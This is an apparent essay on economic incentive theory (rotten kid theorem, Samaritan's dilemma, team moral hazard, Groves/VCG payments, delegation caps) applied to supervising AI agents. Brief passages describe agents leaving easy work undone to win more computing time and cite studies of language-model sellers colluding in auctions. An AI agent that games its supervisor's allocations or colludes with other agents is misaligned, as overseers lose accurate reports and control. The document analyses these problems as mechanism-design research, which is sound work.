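In one of their examples, kid i's utility is log xᵢ + αᵢf(Q), where αᵢ is how strongly the kid values the shared good. Suppose f is also the logarithm, the family has 120, and the parent weighs the kids equally. Each kid then wants the family to spend 120αᵢ/(1 + αᵢ) on the shared good. If α is 1 for kid one and 1/2 for kid two, kid one wants 60 and kid two wants 40. Kid one pays the whole 60, assuming she has that much, and kid two pays nothing. The parent would have chosen about 51. Kid one overspends because the parent then divides the remaining money equally, which makes kid two bear half the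 cost.

The outcome is efficient if the kids have identical preferences and the parent treats them identically. Chiappori and Werning also find some unequal families with efficient outcomes, including ones whose members' utilities don't have Bergstrom's form, but a slight change in anyone's tastes would generally make those outcomes inefficient.

*Rotten Spouses, Family Transfers and Public Goods* (Cremer and Roeder, 2014) shows that a slight mismatch can matter little. It studies a selfish couple who share the housework, each with an altruistic parent who will leave a bequest. An hour of housework costs a spouse an hour's wage, but that spouse's parent makes up half of the loss with a larger bequest. The spouse therefore bears half the cost of something that two people enjoy, which is the right incentive if their wages are equal. In that case, the couple does the efficient amount of housework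 unless one parent is much richer, when only the richer parent's child contributes. If the wages differ, the result is almost never efficient, but it comes close when the wages are similar and the parents' wealth is not too unequal.

Cremer and Roeder conclude that the known failures don't seriously undermine Becker's insight, because a caring parent still brings about some cooperation among selfish people. That seems right for their couple, but it is too generous as a general rule, since the manager who maximises the sum of the logarithms gets no work out of Ana and Ben.

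### All-or-nothing choices

Bergstrom reports that Lundberg and Pollak found a "dramatic failure" of the theorem when families face all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move or have a child. One such choice can waste a great deal. Suppose the manager has 2 to divide and still maximises the sum of the logarithms. Ana could take a job in another town that would add 1.8 to the pool, but being away from home would halve what money is worth to her. If she stays, each cook gets 1. If she goes, each gets 1.9, which is worth 0.95 to Ana and 1.9 to Ben. She stays because going would leave her 0.05 worse off, even though Ben would gain 0.9.

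Both would have done better if she had gone and the manager had given her 2.2 and Ben 1.6. But she knew that once she was away, the manager would prefer an equal split. Dijkstra notes that whenever subordinates who act first keep a caring supervisor from reaching its first best, some other outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

The theorem can hold for yes-or-no choices, because its proof only compares values of F. If moving lowered Ana's utility by a fixed 0.95 and left the value of her money unchanged, F would rise from 2 to 2.85. The manager would give each cook half of that, so Ana would move. Big decisions are a problem when they also change what money is worth to the person making them, as moving house or having a child easily can.

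### What the condition would ask of AI agents

These economists write about families and governments, so applying the condition to AI agents is an inference. It would require a reward that the supervisor can move from one agent to another, and whose worth to an agent doesn't depend on what that agent has done. (It could depend on the acts if it changed equally for everyone.)

Points might meet this requirement. Suppose each agent tries to maximise its own task score plus any bonus points, and the supervisor divides a fixed pot of 100 points to even out the totals. A point adds 1 to an agent's total whatever the agent did. If one of two agents gives up 5 on its own task to add 9 to the other's, the sum rises by 4 and each agent's total rises by 2. The pot has to be limited because a supervisor that could create points freely could raise every total without the agents helping each other.

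Computing time is a less suitable reward if agents want it only for their own tasks. An agent can make its next hour of computing more productive by leaving the easy parts of its task undone. A supervisor that allocates hours where they achieve the most will then give that agent more of them, so the agent gains from its unfinished work much as Ana gains from her idle day.

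## Does it matter whether the supervisor acts first or last?

In Becker's family and in the cooks' kitchen, the supervisor divides the money after everyone else has acted. Economists who study altruism give conflicting advice about this timing. The rotten kid theorem suggests that a caring supervisor should act last, because subordinates behave well only if she can still reward them. The Samaritan's dilemma suggests that she should decide her gifts before the others act, because people who expect help have a reason to become needy.

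### The last word

Becker didn't discuss the order of moves. Dijkstra credits Hirshleifer with first pointing out, in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism* (1977), that the theorem needs the altruist to move last. Hirshleifer cited King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and then has to depend on their kindness.

Suppose a kid plays the drums for x hours a day. Playing is worth 10x − x² to her, measured in money, and the noise costs her parent 4x. If the parent hands over an allowance in the morning, the kid plays until more drumming is worth nothing to her, which takes 5 hours. She gains 25 and the parent loses 20. If the parent instead waits until evening and transfers money to make them equally well off, the family's total gain is 6x − x² and the kid gets half of it. She now stops after 3 hours, when that total is largest. Before the transfer, she gains 21 and the parent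 loses 12, so the family gains 9 instead of 5.

A supervisor can't always wait to act last. Collins notes in *Altruists and the knowledge problem* that a child will normally have the last word over a parent. A parent can hold money back for a bequest, but can't change the bequest after death.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

*The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 1975) describes the opposite problem, in which a helper does badly by waiting. Suppose a helper has 60 units of money, and a recipient could earn 60 by working all day. As with the cooks, the recipient's utility is money multiplied by the fraction of the day left free. The helper wants them both to have the same amount of money.

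| | Gift | Fraction of day worked | Recipient's money | Recipient's utility | Helper's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helper acts last | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| helper acts first | 20 | 1/3 | 40 | 26.67 | 40 |
| gift stays at 30 and recipient works | 30 | 1/4 | 45 | 33.75 | 30 |

If the helper acts last, every 1 the recipient earns reduces the gift by 0.5, so the recipient doesn't work. If the helper gives 20 in the morning and then stops, the recipient keeps everything they earn and works a third of the day.

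The last row shows what is lost when the helper acts last. If the gift stayed at 30, the recipient would be better off working a quarter of the day, and the helper would prefer this too. But a helper who acts last would cut the gift to 22.5 after seeing the recipient's earnings.

### When each order works

Dijkstra's model explains why the two stories give opposite advice. The supervisor, whose own payoff is U₀, chooses a gift y. A single subordinate, whose payoff is U₁, chooses an act x. The supervisor's objective W rises with U₀ at rate W₀ and with U₁ at rate W₁.

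In the Samaritan's case, the supervisor's own payoff is just −y, while U₁ depends on both the gift and the work. The first best satisfies two conditions:

W₀ = W₁ · ∂U₁/∂y and ∂U₁/∂x = 0.

The first condition is that the last bit of money adds as much to W whichever person has it. The second is that, with the gift held fixed, the recipient couldn't gain by working a little more or less. A recipient who already has the gift will choose x to satisfy the second condition anyway, so a supervisor who acts first only has to choose the right gift.

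If the supervisor acts last, the recipient also considers how work will change the gift, and chooses x so that

∂U₁/∂x + (∂U₁/∂y)(dy/dx) = 0.

Here dy/dx is negative, because extra money benefits someone less when they have earned more. For the two terms to cancel, ∂U₁/∂x must be positive. The recipient therefore stops working when more work would still be worthwhile if the gift were fixed.

In the rotten kid's case, the act x changes both incomes, so with a gift of y, U₀ = b₀(x) − y and U₁ = b₁(x) + y. The first best requires W₀ = W₁ and b₀′ + b₁′ = 0, where primes denote derivatives with respect to x. The second condition makes family income as large as possible. A kid who already has the gift ignores the parent's income and sets b₁′ = 0, while a kid who is still waiting for it sets b₁′ + dy/dx = 0.

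At the kid's best choice, a tiny change in x leaves U₁ unchanged. The parent keeps the two payoffs in balance, so U₀ must also stay unchanged, and the gift y must therefore change at the rate b₀′. Replacing dy/dx with b₀′ turns the kid's condition into the parent's. For instance, after 3 hours of drumming, the kid would gain 4 per hour by continuing and the parent would lose 4 per hour, so the gift would fall by 4 per hour.

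With many subordinates, both of Dijkstra's conditions involve the price of each agent's payoff, which Ana lowered by idling. Here the supervisor pays that price out of her own payoff. Acting first reaches the first best for every caring supervisor if and only if each agent i's act satisfies

∂U₀/∂xᵢ + Σ Pⱼ · ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0

at the first best, where Pⱼ is the price of agent j's payoff and the sum covers every subordinate except i. In words, the act's effects on everyone else must cancel out. Prices are the right weights because a supervisor at her first best values each payoff at exactly its price, and would otherwise give that agent more or less. An act that costs one colleague 3 and saves another 3 is therefore harmless if their prices are equal. In an earlier version, *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (2002), Dijkstra had required each of these effects to be zero.

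Acting last achieves the first best for every caring supervisor if and only if no subordinate's action can change any of the prices. Conditional transferable utility is the special case in which the supervisor can only divide up money. The prices can still depend on what the supervisor does. For example, a manager who helps the cooks in person may find each extra hour more tiring, and the condition still holds as long as the cooks can't affect how tiring it is.

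| | Acts can't change prices | Acts can change prices |
|---|---|---|
| Acts affect only the person acting | Either order works: a kid who cares only about money chooses between two jobs | Only acting first works: the recipient decides how much to work |
| Acts also affect others | Only acting last works: the kid plays the drums | Neither order works: two cooks share the proceeds of their work |

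The cooks did no work when the manager divided the pool at the end of the day. They would also do no work for a fixed sum promised in the morning, because working would use up their free time without raising their pay.

In Buchanan's "active" version of the dilemma, the Samaritan also fails to get the recipient to work, whoever moves first. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces the payoffs. The Samaritan most wants to help someone who works, but would still rather help an idler than refuse. The recipient most wants to be idle and helped, and can safely idle in either order because the Samaritan will help anyway. Dijkstra explains that the recipient's idleness affects this Samaritan's payoff as well as the recipient's own.

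A supervisor who acts first can do more by setting terms than by fixing a sum. The parent could announce in the morning that drumming costs 4 an hour. The kid would then stop after 3 hours, because the charge makes her take the harm from the noise into account. The active Samaritan could likewise promise to help only if the recipient works, and the recipient would work if they believed the promise. But the Samaritan would rather help a recipient who doesn't work than refuse, so the recipient has little reason to believe it.

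### Saving and rescue

A Samaritan's dilemma can arise over time even in a family that cares only about money. Money this year and money next year are different goods, and a kid who spends heavily now will value next year's gift more. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extend Becker's model to two periods and find that children may spend too much early on to get larger gifts later. The result is inefficient even though the parent acts last. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, find similar free riding among agents who care about each other, and note that the two agents could be a social bureau and its client, or two units of one organisation.

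Suppose two kids each have 60 this year and nothing next year, when their parent will have 60. Savings earn no interest. Each kid wants the product of their own spending in the two years to be as high as possible, so they prefer spending 36 each year (1,296) to spending 60 this year and 20 next year (1,200). The parent wants the highest product of all five amounts, which are each kid's spending in both years and her own spending next year. Next year, she will therefore want to split whatever money the family has equally among the three of them.

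| | Each kid this year | Each kid next year | Parent next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent evens things out next year | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| parent gives each kid 12 and no more | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A kid who expects the parent to even things out keeps only a third of what she saves, so she saves nothing, whatever her sibling does. If the parent could commit to giving each kid 12 and no more, each would save 24. All three would be better off, and the parent would reach her first best.

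But suppose kid one ignores the announcement and spends all 60. Next year she has nothing, her sibling has 24 and the parent has 60. If the parent keeps her word, kid one lives on 12 while the others have 36 each. Keeping her word can't undo the spending, and the parent would now prefer everyone to have 28. Kid one therefore gets 60 this year and 28 next year, which she prefers to 36 in both. Her sibling can reason the same way, and if both overspend, each gets 60 and then 20. A threat to give nothing to either kid if one overspends would be even harder for this parent to carry out.

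Schmidtchen (2002), in *To Help or Not to Help*, calls the Samaritan's dilemma a problem of time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Dijkstra concludes that a government that aims at social welfare can reach the optimum in this situation only if it can commit to a policy. Under the conditions of the rotten kid theorem, it can reach the optimum by responding as it sees fit once people have acted.

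Buchanan thought that keeping such a commitment takes "strategic courage", because refusing to help hurts the helper immediately and benefits them only later. According to an article in the economics publication ProMarket, he feared that modern people had become too "soft" for this. In the model of *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show that courage.

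But undersaving doesn't follow from altruism alone. Lindbeck and Weibull show that if parent and child decide how much to save at the same time, there can be more than one equilibrium, including a better one in which the child doesn't rely on a rescue. Lagerlöf (1999) finds that with even slight uncertainty, the outcome can be arbitrarily close to efficient, or people can save too much. The kids in the example also know exactly how generous their parent will be. Young Danes would be unwise to spend everything in the hope of a rescue, because their families replaced so little of their lost income.

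### Remedies and their costs

A supervisor who can't trust herself to refuse a rescue later can give the money away first. In Bruce and Waldman's model, a large enough early gift leaves the parent with too little to make a later one, so the child stops overspending. In the example, the parent would have to arrange this year to give each kid 15, leaving herself 30. Each kid would then have 75 and spend 37.5 a year. A kid's best way to exploit a rescue would be to spend 52.5 this year and 26.25 next year, which she likes slightly less than 37.5 in both years.

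This fixes the saving problem, but the parent has to give more than she would like. If she gave each kid only the ideal 12, one of them could spend 54 this year and, after a rescue, 27 next year, which that kid would prefer to 36 in each year. An early gift also leaves the parent with less to spend on a kid who falls ill. An organisation that fixes its departments' budgets runs the same risk, and the budgets only work if the departments believe head office can't find more money.

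Another approach is to take the decision away from the recipient. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security to reduce free riding between individuals. A rule that made each kid save 24 would produce the first best without any promise from the parent, because she would then want to give each kid 12. But whoever writes the rule has to know the right amount, and a single amount won't suit people with different needs.

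Help in kind can also change what the recipient wants to do. A column on the economics site VoxEU describes a 1991 argument by Bruce and Waldman about people who qualify for benefits only while they are poor. They have less reason to invest in raising their future income, because they would bear the cost of the investment and lose the benefits. Giving them training instead of cash avoids this problem, since they can't spend the training today and may need less help later.

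Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces effort. For example, a farmer might work four hours a day and not grow quite enough to eat. Food that just covers the shortfall needn't change those hours, but more food might cut them to two. A tractor and some training might raise them to eight if there is spare land to farm. Without it, the farmer may rent out the tractor and work less, so the helper has to know a good deal about the recipient.

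In Philippine household data, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances are generally associated with shorter working hours, but with longer hours among people who already work a lot. The negative link fits the dilemma, but it could also arise because relatives send more to people who can't find work. In-kind benefits can also discourage work. According to the VoxEU column, some programmes cut benefits off so sharply that a household earning one dollar more may lose benefits worth much more than that.

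The supervisor can also delegate the decision to someone less caring. Schmidtchen considers punishment in a repeated game, a change in the order of moves, and delegation to an agent, and concludes that only delegation works. Hagen discusses delegation in foreign aid, where governments may leave their citizens' needs unmet because they expect donors to step in. Svensson had proposed in 2000 that donors delegate the decision to an agency less concerned with poverty than they are. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that a charity can instead bind itself with rules, based on the history of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

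Suppose the parent hands her 60 to a trustee, who gives a kid money only until the kid has a quarter of what the parent has left. A kid who saved nothing would get at most 12. Since 60 and 12 is worse for her than 30 and 30, each kid saves half her income, and the trustee gives them nothing. By the parent's own measure, this is better than rescuing them, though worse than 36 for everyone. The kids are worse off than if she had rescued them, because they would rather have 60 and 20. If a kid does end up penniless, the parent will want to overrule the trustee, so the arrangement works only if she can't.

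## Can payments align agents whose effort and information are hidden?

Becker's family head saw every member's income, and the kitchen manager saw how long each cook had worked, but most supervisors see less. In economics, a hidden action is anything a subordinate does that the supervisor can't observe, such as how hard they work. Hidden information is anything a subordinate knows that the supervisor doesn't, such as how much a workshop could produce with a new machine.

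Even a caring supervisor has less influence over agents when she can't see their effort. The cooks whose utility was x − 2h² each worked a quarter of the day because the manager compensated them for their effort when she divided the money. If she sees only the pooled money at the end of the day, she has no reason to favour either cook and splits it equally. Each cook then bears all the effort of working a little more but gets only half the money it adds, so each works only an eighth of the day.

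### Why dividing the output fails

Suppose Ana and Ben run a business together. Ana chooses effort e₁ and Ben chooses effort e₂. Their output is e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs the person making it e²/2. If they share the output equally, Ana chooses e₁ to maximise (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2, which gives e₁ = 1/2, and Ben does the same. Output is 1 and the efforts cost 0.125 each, leaving a surplus of 0.75. A single optimiser would set both efforts to 1, for an output of 2, a total cost of 1 and a surplus of 1.

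Larger groups achieve a smaller share of the possible surplus. With n members, each gets 1/n of what they add, so each chooses an effort of 1/n. Ten people produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5. Unequal shares don't help Ana and Ben. If Ana gets everything, she works fully and Ben does no work, and the surplus falls to 0.5.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when a group has more than one member, no payment rule that balances the budget makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, whatever shares it uses. (Moral hazard is the economists' name for the problem hidden actions cause.) A rule balances the budget if the payments always add up to exactly the group's output, x. Agent i's utility is sᵢ(x) − vᵢ(aᵢ), where sᵢ(x) is the agent's pay and vᵢ(aᵢ) is the cost to the agent of effort aᵢ. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof.

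The proof is short if pay changes smoothly with output. At the efficient efforts, a little more effort adds as much output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Agent i, however, stops where the extra pay equals the extra cost:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both conditions hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means each agent receives all of any extra output. But the agents' shares of an extra unit must add up to 1, so two or more agents can't each receive all of it.

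Border shows that this argument also applies to rules with sudden drops in pay, such as a heavy fine for missing a target. Suppose Ana and Ben's output falls from 2 to 1.9 because one of them cut their effort from 1 to 0.9, which saved that person 0.095. The rule can't depend on who it was, so to deter them both it must lower each one's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. But output, and therefore total pay, falls by only 0.1, so at least one of them loses less than 0.095 and gains by slacking.

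### An outsider who keeps the money

The group could reach the first best if total pay could fall by more than output does. Holmstrom therefore gives the principal the new job of running a pay scheme that doesn't balance the budget. Other economists call this role a budget breaker. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short, and an outsider keeps whatever is left. Full effort costs each of them 0.5 and leaves them with 0.4. If either does less, neither is paid, so full effort is now an equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because either of them would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to reach the target alone.

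The outsider could instead pay each of them the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Ana then keeps everything she adds, so she chooses an effort of 1 whatever Ben does. At an output of 2, each gets 1, so the payments add up to the output. If output is 1.9, each gets 0.9 and the outsider keeps 0.1, and if it is 2.1, each gets 1.1 and the outsider has to put in 0.1.

An outsider who keeps forfeited pay profits when the group fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, use this to explain why firms rely more on active monitoring than on budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervision. Under the bonus scheme, the outsider gets 0.2 if Ana and Ben succeed. Suppose the outsider secretly offers Ana 0.5 to do nothing. Ben alone produces 1, which the outsider keeps. After paying Ana, the outsider has 0.5 instead of 0.2, and Ana has 0.5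 instead of 0.4. Ben is paid nothing for his work, and the surplus has halved. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, works out when such cheating is possible and designs a payment scheme for the outsider that removes the temptation.

A benevolent outsider has the opposite weakness. If output comes to 1.9, a supervisor who cares about Ana and Ben will usually want to hand it over to them. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that members who see a low output would all like to repudiate the contract and share what there is. But if Ana and Ben expect the supervisor to forgive them and split the output equally, they go back to efforts of 1/2. Like the parent who couldn't refuse a rescue, she needs to commit to withholding the pay. A supervisor who valued money equally whoever held it would have no reason to forgive a shortfall, because moving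 money wouldn't change her objective, and no reason to cause one, because shirking would lower it. But she would have no reason to withhold the pay either, so a little sympathy could lead her to forgive the shortfall.

Rasmusen also shows that a group may need no outsider if its members dislike risk. Suppose Ana and Ben mind losing a unit of money twice as much as they enjoy gaining one. They agree to split an output of 2 or more equally, but to toss a coin if output falls short. The winner takes the whole output and another 1 from the loser. If Ana cuts her effort to 1/2, which is her best way to cheat, she has an even chance of gaining 2.5 or losing 1. She values this gamble at (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25, which leaves 0.125 after the cost of her effort, compared with 0.5 if she works fully. The gamble makes both of them worse off, even though all the money stays in the group.

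Holmstrom's theorem therefore depends on utility being linear in money. In larger groups, Rasmusen finds that if any budget-balancing contract works, so does the harshest lottery, which rewards one random member and punishes all the others. The members must be unable to cancel the lottery, though, because they would all prefer to do so before the draw. Rasmusen's model also assumes that luck doesn't affect output. If output can be low despite everyone's efforts, the lottery will sometimes ruin people who did nothing wrong.

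Repetition can also help. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that a team working together repeatedly can reach the first best through self-enforcing bonuses, and asks whether it can also pool its members' information. Its example is a cycling team whose managers had the riders support a contender for the overall title on a day when he was unwell and the sprinter Cavendish was strong.

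### Paying each unit for the others' results

Groves designed his payments for cases like that of the two workshop managers who both claimed a machine would yield 10. Suppose there are now three managers, and the machine would yield 10 in Ana's workshop, 7 in Ben's and 4 in Cleo's. Only the managers know these numbers, and each keeps their own workshop's output. The head sends the machine to the workshop whose manager reports the highest yield.

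In Groves's scheme, the head also pays each manager the value that the other workshops get from the decision, according to their managers' reports. The table shows what happens to each manager who lies while the other two are honest.

| Manager | Report | Machine goes to | Own output | Payment | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 (true) | Ana | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ana | 5 | Ben | 0 | 7 | 7 |
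| Ben | 7 (true) | Ana | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 12 | Ben | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Cleo | 4 (true) | Ana | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleo | 12 | Cleo | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ben gains nothing by taking the machine from Ana, because he loses a payment of 10 to get an output of 7.

The general argument takes a few steps. Let vᵢ(d) be what decision d is really worth to manager i, and rⱼ(d) what manager j reports it to be worth. Manager i ends up with

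vᵢ(d) + Σ rⱼ(d),

where the sum covers everyone except i. Manager i's own report doesn't appear in this expression, so it matters only through its effect on d. The head chooses the d that maximises rᵢ(d) + Σ rⱼ(d). If i reports truthfully, then rᵢ is the same as vᵢ, and the head is maximising exactly what i ends up with. No lie can lead to a better decision for i.

Honest reporting is each manager's best choice whatever the others report, so no manager has to guess their reports. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. If everyone is honest, the head's decision also maximises the true total.

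In Groves's model, the managers also make decisions inside their units, which the head may not see. This causes no trouble because each unit keeps its own output, which gives its manager an incentive to run it well. Ana and Ben's business was different because their efforts went into one shared output. The head pays managers according to what the other units should earn if everyone decides well, so one manager's pay doesn't suffer when another runs a unit badly, whereas under profit sharing it would. A wage that depends on making the right decision would also protect them, but the head would have to know the right decision. Under Groves's scheme, the head needs only the reports and doesn't need to know how accurate they are.

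### Balancing the books

The payments in the table are expensive because Ben and Cleo each receive 10 from the head, although the machine produces only 10. The head can recover money by charging each manager a fee, as long as the manager's own report can't affect it. A common choice is the most that the others could have achieved without that manager, which is 7 for Ana and 10 each for Ben and Cleo. After the fees, Ben and Cleo neither pay nor receive anything, and Ana pays 7, the amount Ben loses because she has the machine.

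This is the same as the auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, describes the general version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that "difference rewards", which engineers use to train groups of learning agents, rest on the same property, because they also subtract a term that the agent's own report doesn't affect.

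The head now has 7 left over and can't safely give it back. If the head split it equally, each manager would get 2.33. Ben could then raise his refund to 3.3 by reporting 9.9 instead of 7. Ana would still get the machine, but she would pay 9.9. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) cites several proofs that no mechanism can make truth-telling dominant, always choose efficiently and also balance the budget. The imbalance can also be a deficit. Vickrey found that an agency running a market this way would have to pay suppliers more than it collected from buyers.

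A head who keeps the money would benefit if Ben exaggerated, since Ana would then pay more. Gaynor notes that the budget breaker's temptation to cheat also arises in schemes for getting people to reveal how much they want a public good. Ideally, the surplus would go to someone who cannot influence the reports.

### Agents that collude

Groves's payments make lying unprofitable for anyone acting alone. Green and Laffont give an example of what two people can do together. Suppose a project is worth −3 to Ana and +1 each to Ben and Cleo. The head adopts it if the reports add up to zero or more. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the net loss this causes the others. If everyone is honest, the total is −1 and the head rejects the project. Ben could get it adopted by reporting +3, but he would have to pay 2 for something worth 1 to him.

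If Ben and Cleo both report +3, the total is +3. If only one of their reports were removed, the total would be zero and the project would still go ahead. Neither report changes the decision alone, so neither Ben nor Cleo pays anything. Each gains 1 and Ana loses 3.

Adjusting the fees cannot prevent this. Green and Laffont prove that if a mechanism always chooses efficiently and makes truth-telling dominant for individuals, groups of any size from two upwards can sometimes gain by lying together. A head who knows who is colluding can treat them as one agent, but often the head won't know. The colluders take a risk. If Ana had reported −5, the project would still have gone ahead, but Ben and Cleo would each have paid 2. Green and Laffont show that in a large population, uncertainty about other agents' reports makes it very unlikely that any small group could gain more than a trivial amount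 per member. This result offers little protection to a supervisor with three subordinates who know each other well.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that bidders who ought to lose can collude to win. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. One company would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for just one, while two smaller companies would each pay $0.5 billion for one. The big company should get both. But if the small companies each bid $2 billion, they win a licence each and pay nothing, because if either one dropped out, the best use of the licences would still appear to be worth $2 billion. A single bidder can do the same by entering under two names.

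*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) finds that, in markets where language models played both buyers and sellers, the sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages in ordinary language. A double auction matches buyers' bids with sellers' asking prices and doesn't use Groves's payments, so the result is stronger evidence about the agents' readiness to collude than about Groves's scheme.

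### What the payment has to be worth

Groves's argument adds a manager's output and payment together, so a unit of payment must be worth the same to the manager whatever the head decides. Suppose the head pays in steel, and steel is worth only half as much to a workshop without the machine. If Ben reports honestly and doesn't get the machine, his payment of 10 is worth only 5 to him. He does better by exaggerating to get the machine, which is worth 7. Bergstrom's condition for the rotten kid theorem rules out the same kind of change, which occurred when Ana's idling affected what money was worth to her.

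A limited budget causes a similar problem. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's licence auctions, a bidder values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but can't bid more than $1.2 billion. A second bidder offers $0.8 billion for one licence, and a third offers either $1.1 billion or nothing. If the third offers nothing, the first should bid less than $0.4 billion for a single licence to win both. If the third offers $1.1 billion, the first must bid more than $0.8 billion for a single licence to win one. The first bidder's best bid depends on what the third does, so it has no dominant strategy.

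Each agent must also be able to determine its own value without knowing what the others know. Groves assumed that the managers' private information was independent. Ausubel and Milgrom note that truth-telling is no longer a dominant strategy when one bidder's value depends on another's information. For example, if three bidders for an oil field each hold a different survey of the same oil, the field's value to each bidder depends on the others' surveys as well.

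The payment can be a change in budget instead of cash. Safronov suggests that a mayor could shift investment between districts, or a chief executive could shift research funds between hospitals, so that each district's or hospital's budget reflects how its report affects the others.

### Do agents tell the truth when it pays?

A dominant strategy is useful only if agents recognise it. Human bidders in second-price auctions often bid too much, and some language models bid too little. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. The models' average bids were between $0.5 and $5.3 below their true values. When a rising price replaced the sealed bids, and the models only had to say at each step whether they wanted to stay in, the average gap fell to between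 $0.1 and $1.2.

Laying out the possible outcomes in the prompt roughly halved the models' errors, but prompting them to think about their opponents' beliefs tended to make their play worse. Zhu and colleagues picked these older or smaller models because they still made mistakes. More capable models already bid almost truthfully.

Small bidding errors needn't change who wins. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a similar auction 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, and the other did so in only 3.3 per cent of trials. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial, because the second model's bids were close to its true values. Errors of that size are more likely to change the winner when two agents' values are nearly equal, but then choosing the wrong agent loses little value.

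*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a language model can rank the same options differently under different prompts, so it has no single true valuation for the payments to reveal. This is a serious problem if someone can change the prompt between the report and the outcome, or if the supervisor wants to know what the model prefers in general. It is less serious for an agent that keeps the same instructions throughout, since those instructions can give it a definite valuation to report.

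### Payments compared with care

Under Groves's scheme, each manager's total payoff before any fees is their own output plus everyone else's. The managers therefore act as if each cared about every colleague as much as about themselves, although none of them cares about the others. The head doesn't have to care about them either, and could want only to maximise total output.

A caring head can sometimes manage without these payments. Suppose the head can collect the machine's output and always divides it equally. Ben then gets a third of 10 if he is honest and a third of 7 if he takes the machine, so he tells the truth, and the head hands out exactly what was collected. Becker's theorem still holds when information is hidden, as long as the head can see the output and share it out.

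A head who evens out the managers' gains gives them a reason to misreport when the results are hidden too. Suppose the machine makes the work less tiring, and only the manager who gets it knows how much that is worth. The head then has to rely on the managers' reports. If Ana's benefit is 10 and she reports it truthfully, the head takes 6.67 from her and gives 3.33 to each of the other two, leaving her with 3.33. If she reports 7.5, she still gets the machine but gives up only 5, so she keeps 5. Under Groves's system of payments and fees, she would pay 7 whether she reported 7.5 or 10, so she would have no reason to understate her benefit.

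To get this honesty, the head must be able to collect 7 from Ana, whereas Becker's head only gives. The head must also stick to the rule once the reports are in. By then Ana is 3 better off, Ben and Cleo have nothing, and the head holds 7, which is enough to make all three equally well off. If Ana expects a caring head to break the rule and even things out, she will report 7.5.

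## How much should a supervisor leave to its subordinates?

A supervisor can't always use payments. A head office can rarely adjust a manager's salary for each decision, and some subordinates have no use for money. The supervisor can still control which choices a subordinate may make. If the subordinate knows more than the supervisor but wants something slightly different, extra freedom lets it use its knowledge but also pursue its own aims.

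### Freedom up to a limit

Holmstrom set out this problem in 1977. Suppose Ben runs a division and knows the right size, t, for a new investment. Head office knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ben likes running a big division, so he prefers t + b, where b is his bias. If the division invests y, head office loses (y − t)² and Ben loses (y − t − b)².

If head office decides alone, its best guess is 1/2 and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets Ben choose freely, he always overinvests by b, and the loss is b². When his bias b is 0.1, the loss is only 0.01, so a slightly biased expert does far better than an uninformed supervisor.

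Head office can do better still by letting Ben choose any amount up to a cap of 1 − b, which here is 0.9. As long as t is below 0.8, he invests t + 0.1 as before. Above that he would like more than 0.9 but has to stop there. If t is 0.85, he now invests 0.05 too much instead of 0.1. If t is 0.95, he invests 0.05 too little. The cap never makes his error larger than 0.1 and usually makes it smaller when it binds. The average loss is

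(1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³,

where the first term covers the cases in which Ben gets what he wants and the second covers those in which the cap stops him. With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.0087.

Head office sets the cap at 1 − b because that is the best single investment across all the cases in which the cap binds. A cap of c binds when t is above c − b, and t then averages (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to that average gives c = 1 − b. The formula holds for biases up to 1/2. At a bias of 1/2, the cap is also 1/2 and Ben always chooses it, so head office might as well decide alone.

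Forbidding a range of middling investments wouldn't help. If Ben's favourite fell inside the forbidden range, he would choose the nearer edge, which is as often above his favourite as below it. He would still overinvest by b on average, but less predictably. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a condition under which a simple cap remains best when some values of t are more likely than others. If the bias is constant, the likelihood must not fall too steeply as t rises, and the smaller the bias, the steeper the fall can be.

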